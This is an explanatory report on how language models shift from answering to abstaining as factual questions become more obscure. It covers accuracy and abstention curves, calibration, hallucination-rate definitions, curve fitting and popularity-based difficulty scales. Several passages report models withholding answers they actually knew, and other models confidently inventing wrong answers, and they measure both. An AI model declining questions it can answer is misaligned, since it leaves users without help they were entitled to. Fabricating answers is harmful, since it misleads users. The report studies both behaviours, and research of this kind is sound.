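# Where language models stop answering and start abstaining as questions get harder

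## Knowing, guessing and abstaining

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. A model without a search engine has to answer factual questions from its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Its answers on well-known topics are usually correct. Accuracy falls as questions become more obscure or need more steps of reasoning, and at some point many models begin to reply that they do not know. Such a reply is an abstention. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses the word more broadly to include refusals of harmful requests. Here it means only declining to answer for lack of knowledge, which *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) calls "knowledge refusal".

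Birth years are a convenient running example. Suppose we ask a model for the birth year of each person on a long list ordered by fame, with Albert Einstein near the top and people whose dates appear in a single obituary at the bottom. Somewhere down the list, the model stops giving the right years. It may also stop giving years at all, but not necessarily at the same point.

### Why a fluent answer needs no fact behind it

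Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model works through an enormous collection of text and adjusts its weights to predict each next word better. It accumulates facts because they help with the predictions. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this process in small models trained on invented biographies, each with a birthdate, a birthplace and four other attributes. The models first learned the general statistics, such as which dates and cities occur and how often. They then made no visible progress for a while before learning which date belonged to which person.

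The resulting mechanism resembles a lookup. Attention layers, which move information between words, combine the parts of a name into one internal representation. Feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, then act roughly as a database, with the name as the key and the stored attributes as the value. A later attention layer picks out the attribute the sentence requires.

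A model learns what birth years look like well before it can retrieve any particular person's. When retrieval fails, it can still use those general statistics to produce a year in a plausible century. Zucchet and colleagues found that their models began giving confident wrong values for people absent from the training data at the same time as they learned facts about the people in it. The models were less confident about the absent people, however, and a model would need a difference like this to abstain in the right cases.

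Large models show the same behavior. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January. All were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. Models seldom make this mistake with Einstein's birthday, which appears many times in their training texts.

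Post-training is all the training after pretraining, including fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. It turns a text predictor into an assistant. It can include examples of declining to answer, and this behavior can build on signals the model already has. In Gemma 2, a family of Google models, Ferrando and colleagues found internal signals that separate names the model can recall facts about, such as the basketball player LeBron James, from names it cannot, such as Wilson Brown, an invented player. These signals were present before post-training, and the finished chat model used them when it declined to answer.

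### Three outcomes and two boundaries

A reply to a question with one right answer can be correct, wrong or an abstention. Most of the measurements use these three outcomes, though graders sometimes need a finer scale, because a reply may be right but too imprecise, or may decline and then offer a guess. A forced answer is one that a model gives when its instructions do not allow it to abstain. Forced answers are the closest thing to a direct test of knowledge. Here, a model "knows" a birth year if it gives the correct year when forced to answer.

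The test is imperfect, since a forced answer can be right by luck. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research by Kalai and colleagues, puts the chance of guessing a birthday at 1 in 365. A birth year is easier to guess, because a name and a profession narrow down the period.

The accuracy curve shows the share of correct answers at each level of fame when the model is forced to answer. The knowledge boundary is the level of fame at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its peak to chance. The abstention curve shows how often the model declines to answer in a separate run that allows it to. The answer boundary is the level of fame at which it declines half the time.

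The two boundaries allow four situations. A model may know a birth year and give it. It may know the year but decline at first, then give the right year once its instructions rule out declining. It may answer without knowing, as DeepSeek-V3 did. Or it may not know the year and decline. A single test run cannot separate all four, because an abstention looks the same whether or not the model knew the answer.

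Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with and without instructions to always make a best guess. Without the instructions, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the other 63.2%. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and left only 2.6% unanswered. With the instructions, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% correct, while o4-mini stayed about the same at 20.2%. The two models hold about the same amount of this knowledge, so o4-mini's higher accuracy without the instructions came from answering more readily.

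The same figures give a rough estimate of how often GPT-5-mini withheld an answer it knew. Forcing it to answer added about 6 correct answers per hundred questions, a few of them presumably lucky guesses, and about 56 wrong ones. Most of its abstentions therefore avoided a wrong answer, but in some cases it would have answered correctly. The point at which a model starts abstaining also depends on its instructions as well as the model itself, since adding one sentence to them removed nearly all of the abstentions.

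Ferrando and colleagues changed whether Gemma 2's chat model answered or declined by adjusting its internal signals, without altering the facts stored in its weights. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal, the model declined a question about a well-known basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" signal, it invented an answer about Wilson Brown, after previously declining to answer about him.

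### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Researchers read it from the output probabilities or ask the model to state it in words. If a model asked for a date in a minor composer's life puts a probability of 55% on 1871, 20% on 1872 and the rest on other years, its confidence in the answer 1871 is 55%. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below a certain level, that level is its confidence threshold.

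Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model gives 200 birth years with a confidence of 55% each. It is well calibrated at that level if about 110 are right, and overconfident if only 60 are. Kalai and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, where it rains on about 70% of the days that a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Their 2025 paper reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that confidence matched accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and noticeably less closely after it.

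Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 60% confidence to each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because any confidence threshold would either keep all the answers or reject them all. Suppose a second model gives 40% confidence to each of its 60 right answers and 30% to each of its 40 wrong ones. It is badly underconfident, but a threshold of 35% would remove every error and keep every right answer. A common measure of discrimination, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for the first model and 1 for the second.

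Abstention needs both discrimination and calibration. Discrimination limits how well any confidence threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration determines whether the threshold matches the actual chance of being right. For example, a user who asked the underconfident model to answer only when it was at least 50% sure would get no answers. A well-calibrated model can still make many errors. Kalai and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that a model could answer every question wrongly, report 0% confidence each time, and have no calibration error.

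Whether a model answers or abstains can serve as a crude confidence signal. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When forced to answer the questions it had first declined, it got roughly 9% of them right, assuming its other answers stayed the same. It was therefore more likely to abstain on questions it would have got wrong, but the separation was far from clean.

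### Two hallucination rates

"Hallucination" usually means a plausible but false output. The literature has two main versions of the "hallucination rate", with different denominators. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers by all attempted answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides them by all replies that were not correct, including abstentions. OpenAI's plain-language page uses a third version, which divides them by all questions.

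Suppose a model faces 1,000 birth-year questions, gets 100 right and 100 wrong, and abstains on 800. Bang defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by attempted answers, which gives 50%. Jackson divides wrong answers by wrong answers plus abstentions, which gives 100 out of 900, or 11%. A reader who has an answer can use the first rate to judge how likely it is to be wrong. Someone choosing a model may want the second, which measures how often the model makes something up when it fails to give the right answer. This report calls the first the *error rate when answering* and the second the *guess rate*.

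The difference matters for published results. Jackson and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku among the more reliable of the less knowledgeable models, on the strength of 16% accuracy and a guess rate of 26%. Those two figures imply about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions, so wrong answers outnumbered correct ones. The model was restrained compared with its rivals, but its answers were still more often wrong than right. (Jackson and colleagues also place partly correct answers in the denominator, which does not affect this calculation.)

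The guess rate is also flawed because every abstention lowers it, even when the model could have answered correctly. A model that never answered would get the best possible score, zero.

### What an average hides

Models that abstain equally often can still differ in how often their answers are wrong. On 5,000 questions that Bang and colleagues generated from Wikipedia, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet both abstained on about 57%. When they did answer, Llama was wrong 27% of the time and Claude 56%. Bang and colleagues label all these abstentions "false refusals" because the models had almost certainly trained on Wikipedia. But a model can be unable to recall a fact from its training text, so the label covers both cases where the model withheld an answer it knew and cases where it was right to abstain.

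Two models with identical totals can behave differently along the scale. In the invented figures below, models A and B are each asked for the birth years of 400 people, in four groups of 100. Both know the same birth years and answer whenever they know.

| Group | Known to both | A: wrong | A: abstained | B: wrong | B: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairly well known | 80 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
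| Little known | 20 | 80 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Obscure | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Both models have an accuracy of 50%, an error rate when answering of 33% and a guess rate of 50%. Their knowledge boundary is also the same, between the fairly well-known and little-known groups. Model A answers every question about the little-known group, getting four out of five wrong, then abstains on every question about the obscure group. Model B starts to abstain much earlier, on better-known people, but never abstains on more than half of any group. A user who asks about an obscure person gets no answer from A but has an even chance of getting a false year from B. These differences are visible only in the counts for each group, and expressing a boundary as a number requires fitting a curve to those counts.

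### Too hard, or without an answer

Some questions have no answer that any model could give. Wen and colleagues distinguish abstaining because a question is ambiguous or its answer is unknowable from abstaining because the model lacks the knowledge. A model that abstains when asked for Kalai's birthday does so for lack of knowledge, since the question has a correct answer that a model with other training data might give. No model could give a correct birth year for Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player in Ferrando and colleagues' tests.

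Tests of abstention often use unanswerable questions because these are easy to grade. Bang and colleagues, for example, ask models about a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse and count any description of it as a hallucination. Such questions measure how readily a model invents things, but they cannot help locate a knowledge boundary, because every model scores zero when forced to answer, however much it knows.

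Mixing invented names into a graded test also distorts the averages. If model A also faced 100 invented names and abstained on all of them, its guess rate would drop from 50% to 33%, even though it still gave false birth years for four out of five little-known people. Invented names may be the easier case, since a model can decline simply because the name is unfamiliar. A little-known person is harder because the name may well be familiar from the training text even though the weights contain no birth year for it.

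## Fitting curves to answers and abstentions

To measure the knowledge boundary or the answer boundary, an experimenter needs questions graded by difficulty, two runs over those questions, and a curve fitted to each run.

### Two passes over the same questions

For questions about birth years, one possible difficulty scale is the base-10 logarithm of a person's monthly Wikipedia page views. The logarithm is convenient because views range from a handful to millions. One unit on the scale, called a decade, is a tenfold change in views, and a higher value means an easier question.

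Researchers can also measure difficulty from a model's own results. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o 20 times on each question and used the share of correct runs as the measure. This is workable for studying abstention, but plotting GPT-4o's accuracy against it would be circular, because the measure is itself based on GPT-4o's accuracy.

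The questions should cover the whole scale. A random draw from Wikipedia would contain mostly obscure people and few easy questions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) took 50 questions from each tenth of the popularity ranking in PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works. But tenths of a ranking cover unequal stretches of the scale, so equal steps in log page views suit a curve fit better. Sampling close to the boundary would be more efficient if the experimenter already knew where it was. *ALINE* (2025) describes a system that chooses its own measurements, and it concentrated them near the estimated midpoint when its task was to find a curve's midpoint and slope. Here there are two boundaries in unknown places, so even spacing is the safer start.

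The model then gets every question twice, once with abstention allowed and once with it forbidden. Kumaran and colleagues did this with 1,000 four-option questions, adding abstention as a fifth option in the second run. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, used fewer model calls. They allowed abstention in the first run, then forced answers only to the questions the model had declined, and kept its first answers to the rest.

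A grader marks each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention. Some replies fail to answer even in the forced pass. Among 3,000 forced replies from OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, Moon found 28 abstentions and 432 that hit the length limit. Such replies lower the accuracy curve if they count as errors, so the results should report how many there were.

### From counts to curves

The usual choice for both the accuracy curve and the abstention curve is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape:

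L(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The accuracy at difficulty x is then

A(x) = γ + (1 − γ − κ) · L((x − m) / s)

Here m is the midpoint and s is the scale, with a small s giving a steep curve. The guessing floor γ is the accuracy a model reaches with no knowledge. The lapse rate κ is the share of questions it gets wrong even at the easy end. Accuracy at m is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, so m is the knowledge boundary whatever the values of γ and κ. For example, on a four-option test without lapses, accuracy at the knowledge boundary is 62.5%.

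Abstention falls as questions get easier, so its curve runs the other way:

D(x) = L((m′ − x) / s′)

The midpoint m′ is the answer boundary. L goes from 10% to 90% as z goes from −ln 9 to ln 9, so the width is 2 ln 9 × s′, or about 4.39 s′. This curve can have its own floor and ceiling if a model declines a few questions about celebrities or answers a few about completely unknown people. A model whose abstention rate levels off at 40% has no answer boundary.

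The formula for accuracy comes from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli. Psychophysicists use it to describe, for instance, how often an observer detects a pattern as its contrast rises. Wichmann and Hill give it in this general form in *The psychometric function I*, where L is one of several possible S-shaped functions. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) uses the same formula and the same symbol, κ, for lapses.

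Item response theory, the statistics of educational testing, uses nearly the same curve. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) lists its three parameters as difficulty, discrimination and guessing. "Discrimination" here means the steepness of the curve, not how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. A curve in item response theory usually describes one question across test takers of different ability. To find a boundary, the experimenter instead needs a curve for one test taker across questions of different difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) does this with a logistic curve for each language model. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to models' recall of scholarly references, and Kumaran and colleagues fit a logistic curve to abstentions,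 with confidence in place of popularity.

Fitting means finding the parameters that make the observed counts most probable. If a model correctly answers k of the n questions at level x, that level contributes k ln A(x) + (n − k) ln(1 − A(x)) to the log-likelihood. The computer searches for the parameters that maximize the sum over all levels.

The experimenter usually fixes the guessing floor in advance. On multiple-choice tests it is one divided by the number of options, as in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). For open questions about birth years it is a few percent at most. A fixed floor is a simplification, and *Fitting the psychometric function* notes that perception experiments have disproved the idea that guessing is independent of the stimulus. For example, one of Kumaran's questions about who received an engineering award includes "Golden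 Gate" as an option. A model with no information about the award can still rule that option out, which raises its chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three.

Leaving out the lapse rate can badly distort the estimate of width. Wichmann and Hill describe an observer who completes six blocks of 50 trials and, because of a blink, makes one mistake in the easiest block. That mistake cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if the lapse rate is fixed at zero, but the slope is 1.062 if the lapse rate can vary between 0 and 6%. In the same way, one misgraded reply to an easy question about Einstein could make a model's boundary look nearly twice as gradual. But estimating the lapse rate requires enough very easy questions. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for these fits, data without trials near the ceiling contain almost no information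 about the lapse rate.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that adding a guessing parameter to the curve improved the fit on only one benchmark, and that adding a lapse parameter as well improved it on none. However, the paper counted safe replies to harmful prompts as correct answers, and replying safely is a different task from recalling facts.

Each fitted boundary also needs an error margin. Moon resampled the questions 2,000 times and used the same resamples for every condition. Applying this method to both passes gives an interval for each boundary and for the gap between them.

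### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Difficulty is the logarithm of monthly page views. The model's accuracy curve has a midpoint of 3.0 and a scale of 0.4, and its abstention curve has a midpoint of 2.5 and a scale of 0.3. The model does not guess or lapse.

| Monthly page views | Difficulty scale | Correct when forced | Abstains when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 8% | 84% |
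| 316 | 2.5 | 22% | 50% |
| 562 | 2.75 | 35% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 50% | 16% |
| 3,162 | 3.5 | 78% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 92% | 1% |

The knowledge boundary is at 1,000 views a month and the answer boundary is at 316, half an order of magnitude lower. Between them, the model answers more often than it abstains, although it would get most of the questions wrong. At about 562 views a month (2.75 on the log10 scale), forced accuracy is 35%, but the model still answers 70% of the time.

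The answer boundary is 1.3 decades wide (4.39 × 0.3). Abstention falls from 90% at about 70 views to 10% at about 1,440 views, a roughly 20-fold increase in popularity.

### Where the answer boundary should lie

A gap between the boundaries is not a mistake in itself. Whether a 35% chance of being right is good enough depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. With a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

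p − λ(1 − p)

which is above zero when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, derive this rule for language models. Moon traces the general idea to C. Chow's 1970 work on recognition systems that may reject an input.

The same rule appears with other point values. Kalai and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this into the scheme above, with λ = t/(1 − t). *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses 1 − τ, −τ and 0, so the model should answer when p is above τ. A threshold of 75% is equivalent to a penalty of 3. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents, sets the penalty at 4, which is equivalent to a threshold of 80%. It did not tell the systems about the penalty,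 so its scores measure their default behavior, not their ability to follow a scoring rule.

The accuracy curve converts the required probability into a place on the difficulty scale. Without guessing or lapses, p/(1 − p) equals e^((x − m)/s), and the answer boundary should lie at

x = m + s ln λ

In the example, a penalty of 1 puts the right abstention boundary at 3.0, the same as the knowledge boundary. A penalty of 3 puts it at 3.44, or about 2,750 page views. The model's actual abstention boundary of 2.5 would be right for a penalty of 0.29. If the questions the model answers are typical of their level, each answer at 2.75 loses 0.3 points on average with a penalty of 1, and 1.6 points with a penalty of 3.

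This calculation assumes that the model can judge a question only by the person's popularity. Its best abstention curve would be a vertical step, with a width of zero. A model that could tell whether it had the answer to each question would abstain on exactly the questions it would get wrong, so its abstention curve would be a mirror image of its accuracy curve. The answer boundary would stay at 3.0 for any penalty, and its width would be 4.39 × 0.4, or 1.8 decades. A sharp boundary therefore doesn't prove good self-knowledge, since it could come from a model that reacts only to how famous a name is.

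Stating the penalty in the prompt does not reliably move the boundary. In the example, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 should shift the boundary by 0.9 decades toward better-known people. Moon made the equivalent change on 12 versions of small open models, using a threshold of 90% instead of 50%, and abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and saw almost no change in how often several frontier models abstained. Kalai and colleagues got four frontier models to abstain more by raising the threshold, but at 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than a model that never answers.

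### Why a sharp boundary can look gradual

The width of an abstention curve depends on how abruptly the model switches between answering and abstaining on a single question, and on how far apart the switching points of different questions are. A wide curve therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model switches gradually on each question. A question's switching point is the popularity at which the model would answer it half the time, if the person it asks about could become more or less famous while all else stayed the same.

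Switching points differ because page views only roughly indicate what was in a model's training data. Two people with 1,000 views a month may appear in very different amounts of training text, and one may have a far more distinctive name. *Predictable Confabulations* acknowledges the same weakness in its own scale, which is a proxy for how often a topic appears in training data that only the developers can inspect.

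Accuracy curves have the same problem. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) considers a step function, in which a model recalls a fact reliably once it has appeared often enough in training, but prefers a smooth curve as more realistic. But a smooth curve would also result if every fact had its own step at a different frequency.

Suppose the model switches from answering to abstaining on each question with a logistic scale of 0.1, and the switching points follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. A logistic curve with scale s has a standard deviation of πs/√3, or 1.81s, which is 0.18 here. The combined standard deviation is √(0.18² + 0.5²), or 0.53, and dividing by 1.81 gives a logistic scale of about 0.29. The pooled curve is therefore 1.3 decades wide, almost as gradual as the one in the worked example, even though the model switches within 0.44 decades on each question.

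Repeated sampling can separate the two causes. The experimenter samples several responses to each question near the answer boundary. If these questions all have the same switching point, the model abstains on each about half the time, so two runs of the same question agree about half the time. With the spread-out switching points above, the model almost always abstains on about a third of the questions and almost always answers another third, so two runs agree about 85% of the time. The overall abstention rate is 50% in both cases. A logistic model with a random offset for each question can estimate both the scale of a single switch and the spread of the switching points from these data.

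Pan and colleagues drew 100 replies per question to estimate the probability of an abstention, as a check on their main method, which needs less compute. Moon drew five replies to each of 100 questions from four models. The finished version of OLMo 3 abstained in 66% of its replies and made the same decision all five times on 45% of the questions. If every question had the same 66% chance of an abstention, the decision would have been the same all five times on only about 13%. The chance therefore clearly differed between questions, though partly because some were about better-known subjects. On the other 55% of questions, the decision varied between replies, so even on a single question the switch from answering to abstaining was not abrupt.

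A model's knowledge of a single fact looks closer to all or nothing. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B and called a question known if at least seven were right, and unknown if at least seven were wrong. Only about 5% of roughly 14,000 PopQA questions fell in between. An accuracy curve for such questions must therefore slope largely because it mixes facts the model usually gets right with facts it usually gets wrong.

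Many experiments instead make the model always choose its most probable next word, which gives the same reply every time. The data then don't show whether the model would sometimes answer and sometimes abstain on the same question, leaving only the pooled curve. On multiple-choice tests, the model's output probabilities can replace the repeated runs. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) fits item response curves to the probability of the correct option, and Kumaran and colleagues read off the probabilities of all five options, including the one for abstaining. This doesn't work for open questions, because a model can word a refusal in countless ways.

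### How the prompt moves the curve

The 12 models Moon tested abstained on an average of 20% of questions when the prompt stated a threshold of 75% in the wording of Kalai and colleagues. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The line also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt had no scoring rule.

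Smaller changes to the prompt also affected the abstention rate. Two paraphrases of the same 75% rule produced rates of 35% and 10%, and a version with point penalties produced 24%. Asking for a reply of a few words brought the rate down to 9%. Telling the model it could say "I don't know", without giving a threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

These effects are large compared with the distances the curves are meant to measure. In the worked example, a jump from 20% to 91% at one level of popularity would correspond to moving the answer boundary by 1.1 decades, more than twice the gap between the two boundaries. Comparing models' answer boundaries therefore requires using the same wording for all of them, preferably in several versions.

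Pan and colleagues used four system prompts, from bold to cautious, in the free pass. For five models on SimpleQA, the difference in abstention rate between the most and least cautious runs was about as large as the average rate. The models' ability to abstain on the right questions changed much less, as measured by a rank correlation called the Refusal Index.

A prompt can also fail to produce a usable curve. Kumaran and colleagues warned their models that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and added "It's better to be safe than sorry." Llama 3.1 70B still abstained on only 4% of the questions, and they left it out of the analysis.

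### What counts as an abstention

Many experiments detect abstentions by searching replies for set phrases. Yang and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it contains any phrase on their printed list, which includes "difficult to", "do not have" and "does not provide". "Her early life is difficult to reconstruct, but she was born in 1871" would therefore count as an abstention. The printed list also misses real abstentions, since nothing on it matches "I am unable to verify", a wording their trained model often used to decline.

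A language model acting as judge classifies replies more accurately than a rule that looks for phrases in the first sentence. When Moon compared both methods with hand-checked labels for 240 replies, the judge agreed with the labels on 97.1% and the rule on 83.8%. The rule's errors were also unevenly distributed. For the finished version of SmolLM3, another small open model, the judge counted 10% of replies as abstentions and the rule 0.1%, because this model seldom declined in its opening sentence. The rule's labels would therefore show no answer boundary for such a model.

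The opposite error occurs when a reply opens with doubt and then commits to an answer. Among 1,000 replies from OLMo 3, the rule missed 143 that the judge counted as abstentions and flagged as abstentions 64 that the judge counted as answers. The totals, 62% and 70%, are fairly close only because the two kinds of disagreement partly cancel out. If the two kinds occur at different levels of difficulty, they will also change the shape of the curve.

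Ambiguous questions cause errors that no grader can fully correct. If two composers have the same name, a model may decline because it cannot tell which one the user means, or it may give the right year for the other one and be marked wrong. In questions about well-known people, such cases act like lapses and flatten the fitted curve. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of students' answers to school problems, lists ambiguous wording and guessing among the common reasons for flat curves.

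Steepness may depend heavily on wording in general. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted curves to the same mathematics problems in several languages. A problem's guessing floor was consistently similar across languages, but its steepness in one language was almost unrelated to its steepness in another, with an average rank correlation of about 0.1. Each curve compares models on one problem rather than following one model across difficulty, so the result suggests only that measurements of width might also depend on wording.

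### Free answers and forced answers

The two passes can be combined cleanly only if a model would give the same answer in both. Moon checked this on the questions that the models answered when "I abstain" was an option. Those answers were two to four percentage points less accurate than the ones they gave to the same questions when they couldn't abstain, a difference that chance could explain.

Changed answers can still affect finer comparisons. Moon found that the models withheld more correct answers than a cut-off on their own confidence would have, with the excess equal to 7% of all abstentions. The excess fell to 1% when Moon kept only the questions with unchanged answers, and rose to 15% when Moon scored each free answer as right or wrong on its own merits. Forcing answers to all the questions, not just the declined ones, takes more queries but lets the experimenter run such checks.

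Accuracy among free answers cannot replace the forced pass, because the questions a model answers when it can abstain are easier for it than the others, even at the same popularity. In the worked example, the model can correctly answer 35 of the 100 questions at 2.75, and it answers 70 of them. If those 70 were a random sample, 35% of its answers would be right, but if every abstention avoided an error, 50% would be right, because the 70 would include all 35 correct answers.

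Moon's models were highly selective when they could reply "I abstain", answering fewer than one question in ten. When forced to answer everything, they got 85% of the questions they chose to answer right, compared with 47% of the whole set. In the extreme case where every abstention avoids an error, more than 43% of the free answers in the worked example would be right at every level of difficulty, and the knowledge boundary would not be visible in them at all.

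## Difficulty measured by the popularity of the entity

The worked example used page views to grade the difficulty of birth-year questions. Ideally, an experimenter would use how often each fact appears in the training text, but most developers keep that text private. The popularity of the person, place or work in a question can serve as a substitute because it is public and popular entities tend to appear in more of the text.

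### What each proxy stands in for

Page views show how many people look an entity up, while link centrality measures a page's position in the network of links between pages. Bang and colleagues use harmonic centrality, which is the sum of 1/d over all other pages, where d is the number of links on the shortest path from the other page. A page that thousands of others link to directly scores high even if few people read it. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) counts the links that point to an entity, a number that rises with both page views and mentions in Wikipedia.

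Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, stores facts as separate statements, such as a person's date of birth. The number of statements about an entity measures how thoroughly volunteers have documented it. If the entity is a researcher, another possible measure is the number of citations to their papers, though a much-cited paper doesn't necessarily lead anyone to write about its author.

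*KGHaluBench* (2026) combines page views, links, article length and the number of statements into one score, then adjusts it for the type of entity using average results on questions about that type. The adjustment may help in choosing questions, but it makes the difficulty scale partly circular, like rating questions by GPT-4o's own accuracy.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested whether page views reflect what models have learned. It measured the probability each of 22 models assigned to an entity's name without a surrounding question. The rank correlation with page views averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, so page views are a fair guide to how familiar a name is to a model.

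### PopQA and the popularity cut-off

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, introduced PopQA, a question set that several later experiments use. They sampled facts from Wikidata, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, and turned them into questions. For example, a film and its director become a question about who directed the film. They measured each question's popularity by its subject's monthly page views.

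Accuracy rose with popularity, so Mallen and colleagues built a system that searched for documents when the subject's popularity was below a cut-off and otherwise relied on the model's weights. The rule needs no estimate of the model's confidence, because popularity is known before the model answers. The cut-off is in effect a perfectly sharp answer boundary set by the experimenter. PopQA's original scoring did not count abstentions, so it doesn't show how abstention changes with popularity.

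*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divided questions put to a later model, Llama 3 8B, into three groups by the subject's monthly page views. The model was right on 5% of the questions in the least popular group and 52% in the most popular. Even a cut-off that limited the model to the most popular group would leave almost half its answers wrong.

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, looked at whether popularity affects how a model fails. They collected facts that Llama 2 7B stated correctly in response to one wording but not another, and classified about 50 failures in each of four page-view bands. The model expressed uncertainty in 12 of the failures in the least popular band and in 8 or 9 in each of the others. The sample is small and leaves out facts the model never got right, where abstention matters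 most. But it gives no sign that the model expressed uncertainty much more often about obscure subjects once it had learned the fact.

### Ten bins of link centrality

Bang and colleagues measured answers and abstentions together. They divided 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia articles into ten bins by harmonic centrality and drew 500 from each. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a question about a randomly chosen section of each article, with an answer of at most ten words. The same model graded the replies. Human checks found that 97.2% of the reference answers were correct and that the grader was about 97% accurate in identifying abstentions and 96% in judging correctness.

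The 13 models, most of them from 2024, received the questions in their usual chat format. The results therefore describe their default behavior.

| Model | Abstained | Error rate when answering | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 48% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 51% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 32% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 56% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 37% | 30% |
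| Gemma 2 9B | 23% | 76% | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 16% | 78% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14% | 85% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 81% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 53% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1% | 76% | 24% |

Llama 3.1 405B abstained far more often than GPT-4o. Out of 100 questions, Llama answered about 32 correctly and 12 wrongly, while GPT-4o answered about 53 correctly and 43 wrongly. Under the scoring rule that subtracts λ for each error, Llama scores higher if λ is above about 0.66.

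The share of correct answers rose for every model from the hardest bin to the easiest. The Llama and Claude models abstained more on the harder questions, while GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo seldom abstained at any difficulty. The error rate on answered questions generally fell as questions became easier, including for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, but Llama 3.1 405B's stayed roughly constant.

If about 27% of Llama's answers were wrong in every bin, then the share of all questions it answered correctly must have risen almost entirely because it abstained less. Claude 3 Sonnet abstained just as often overall, but its answers to the harder questions were less reliable, so it would have had to decline more of those questions to keep its error rate constant.

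Bang and colleagues plotted these curves without fitting boundaries to them, but each model's average abstention rate limits where its boundary could be. Each bin holds a tenth of the questions. Even if all of GPT-4o's abstentions were in the hardest bin, it would have abstained on only 41% of that bin, so it has no answer boundary on this scale. Mistral Nemo could have abstained on at most 11% of any bin. If Llama 3.1 405B's abstention rate fell along a symmetrical curve from almost always to almost never, its answer boundary would be in the sixth bin from the hard end. With a flatter curve, the boundary could be elsewhere or absent.

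The experiment didn't include a run in which the models had to answer every question. This matters little for GPT-4o, which answered 96% of the questions, so its share of correct answers at each level of popularity is close to what its accuracy would have been in such a run. Llama might have correctly answered many of the questions it declined, so the limit of its knowledge remains unknown.

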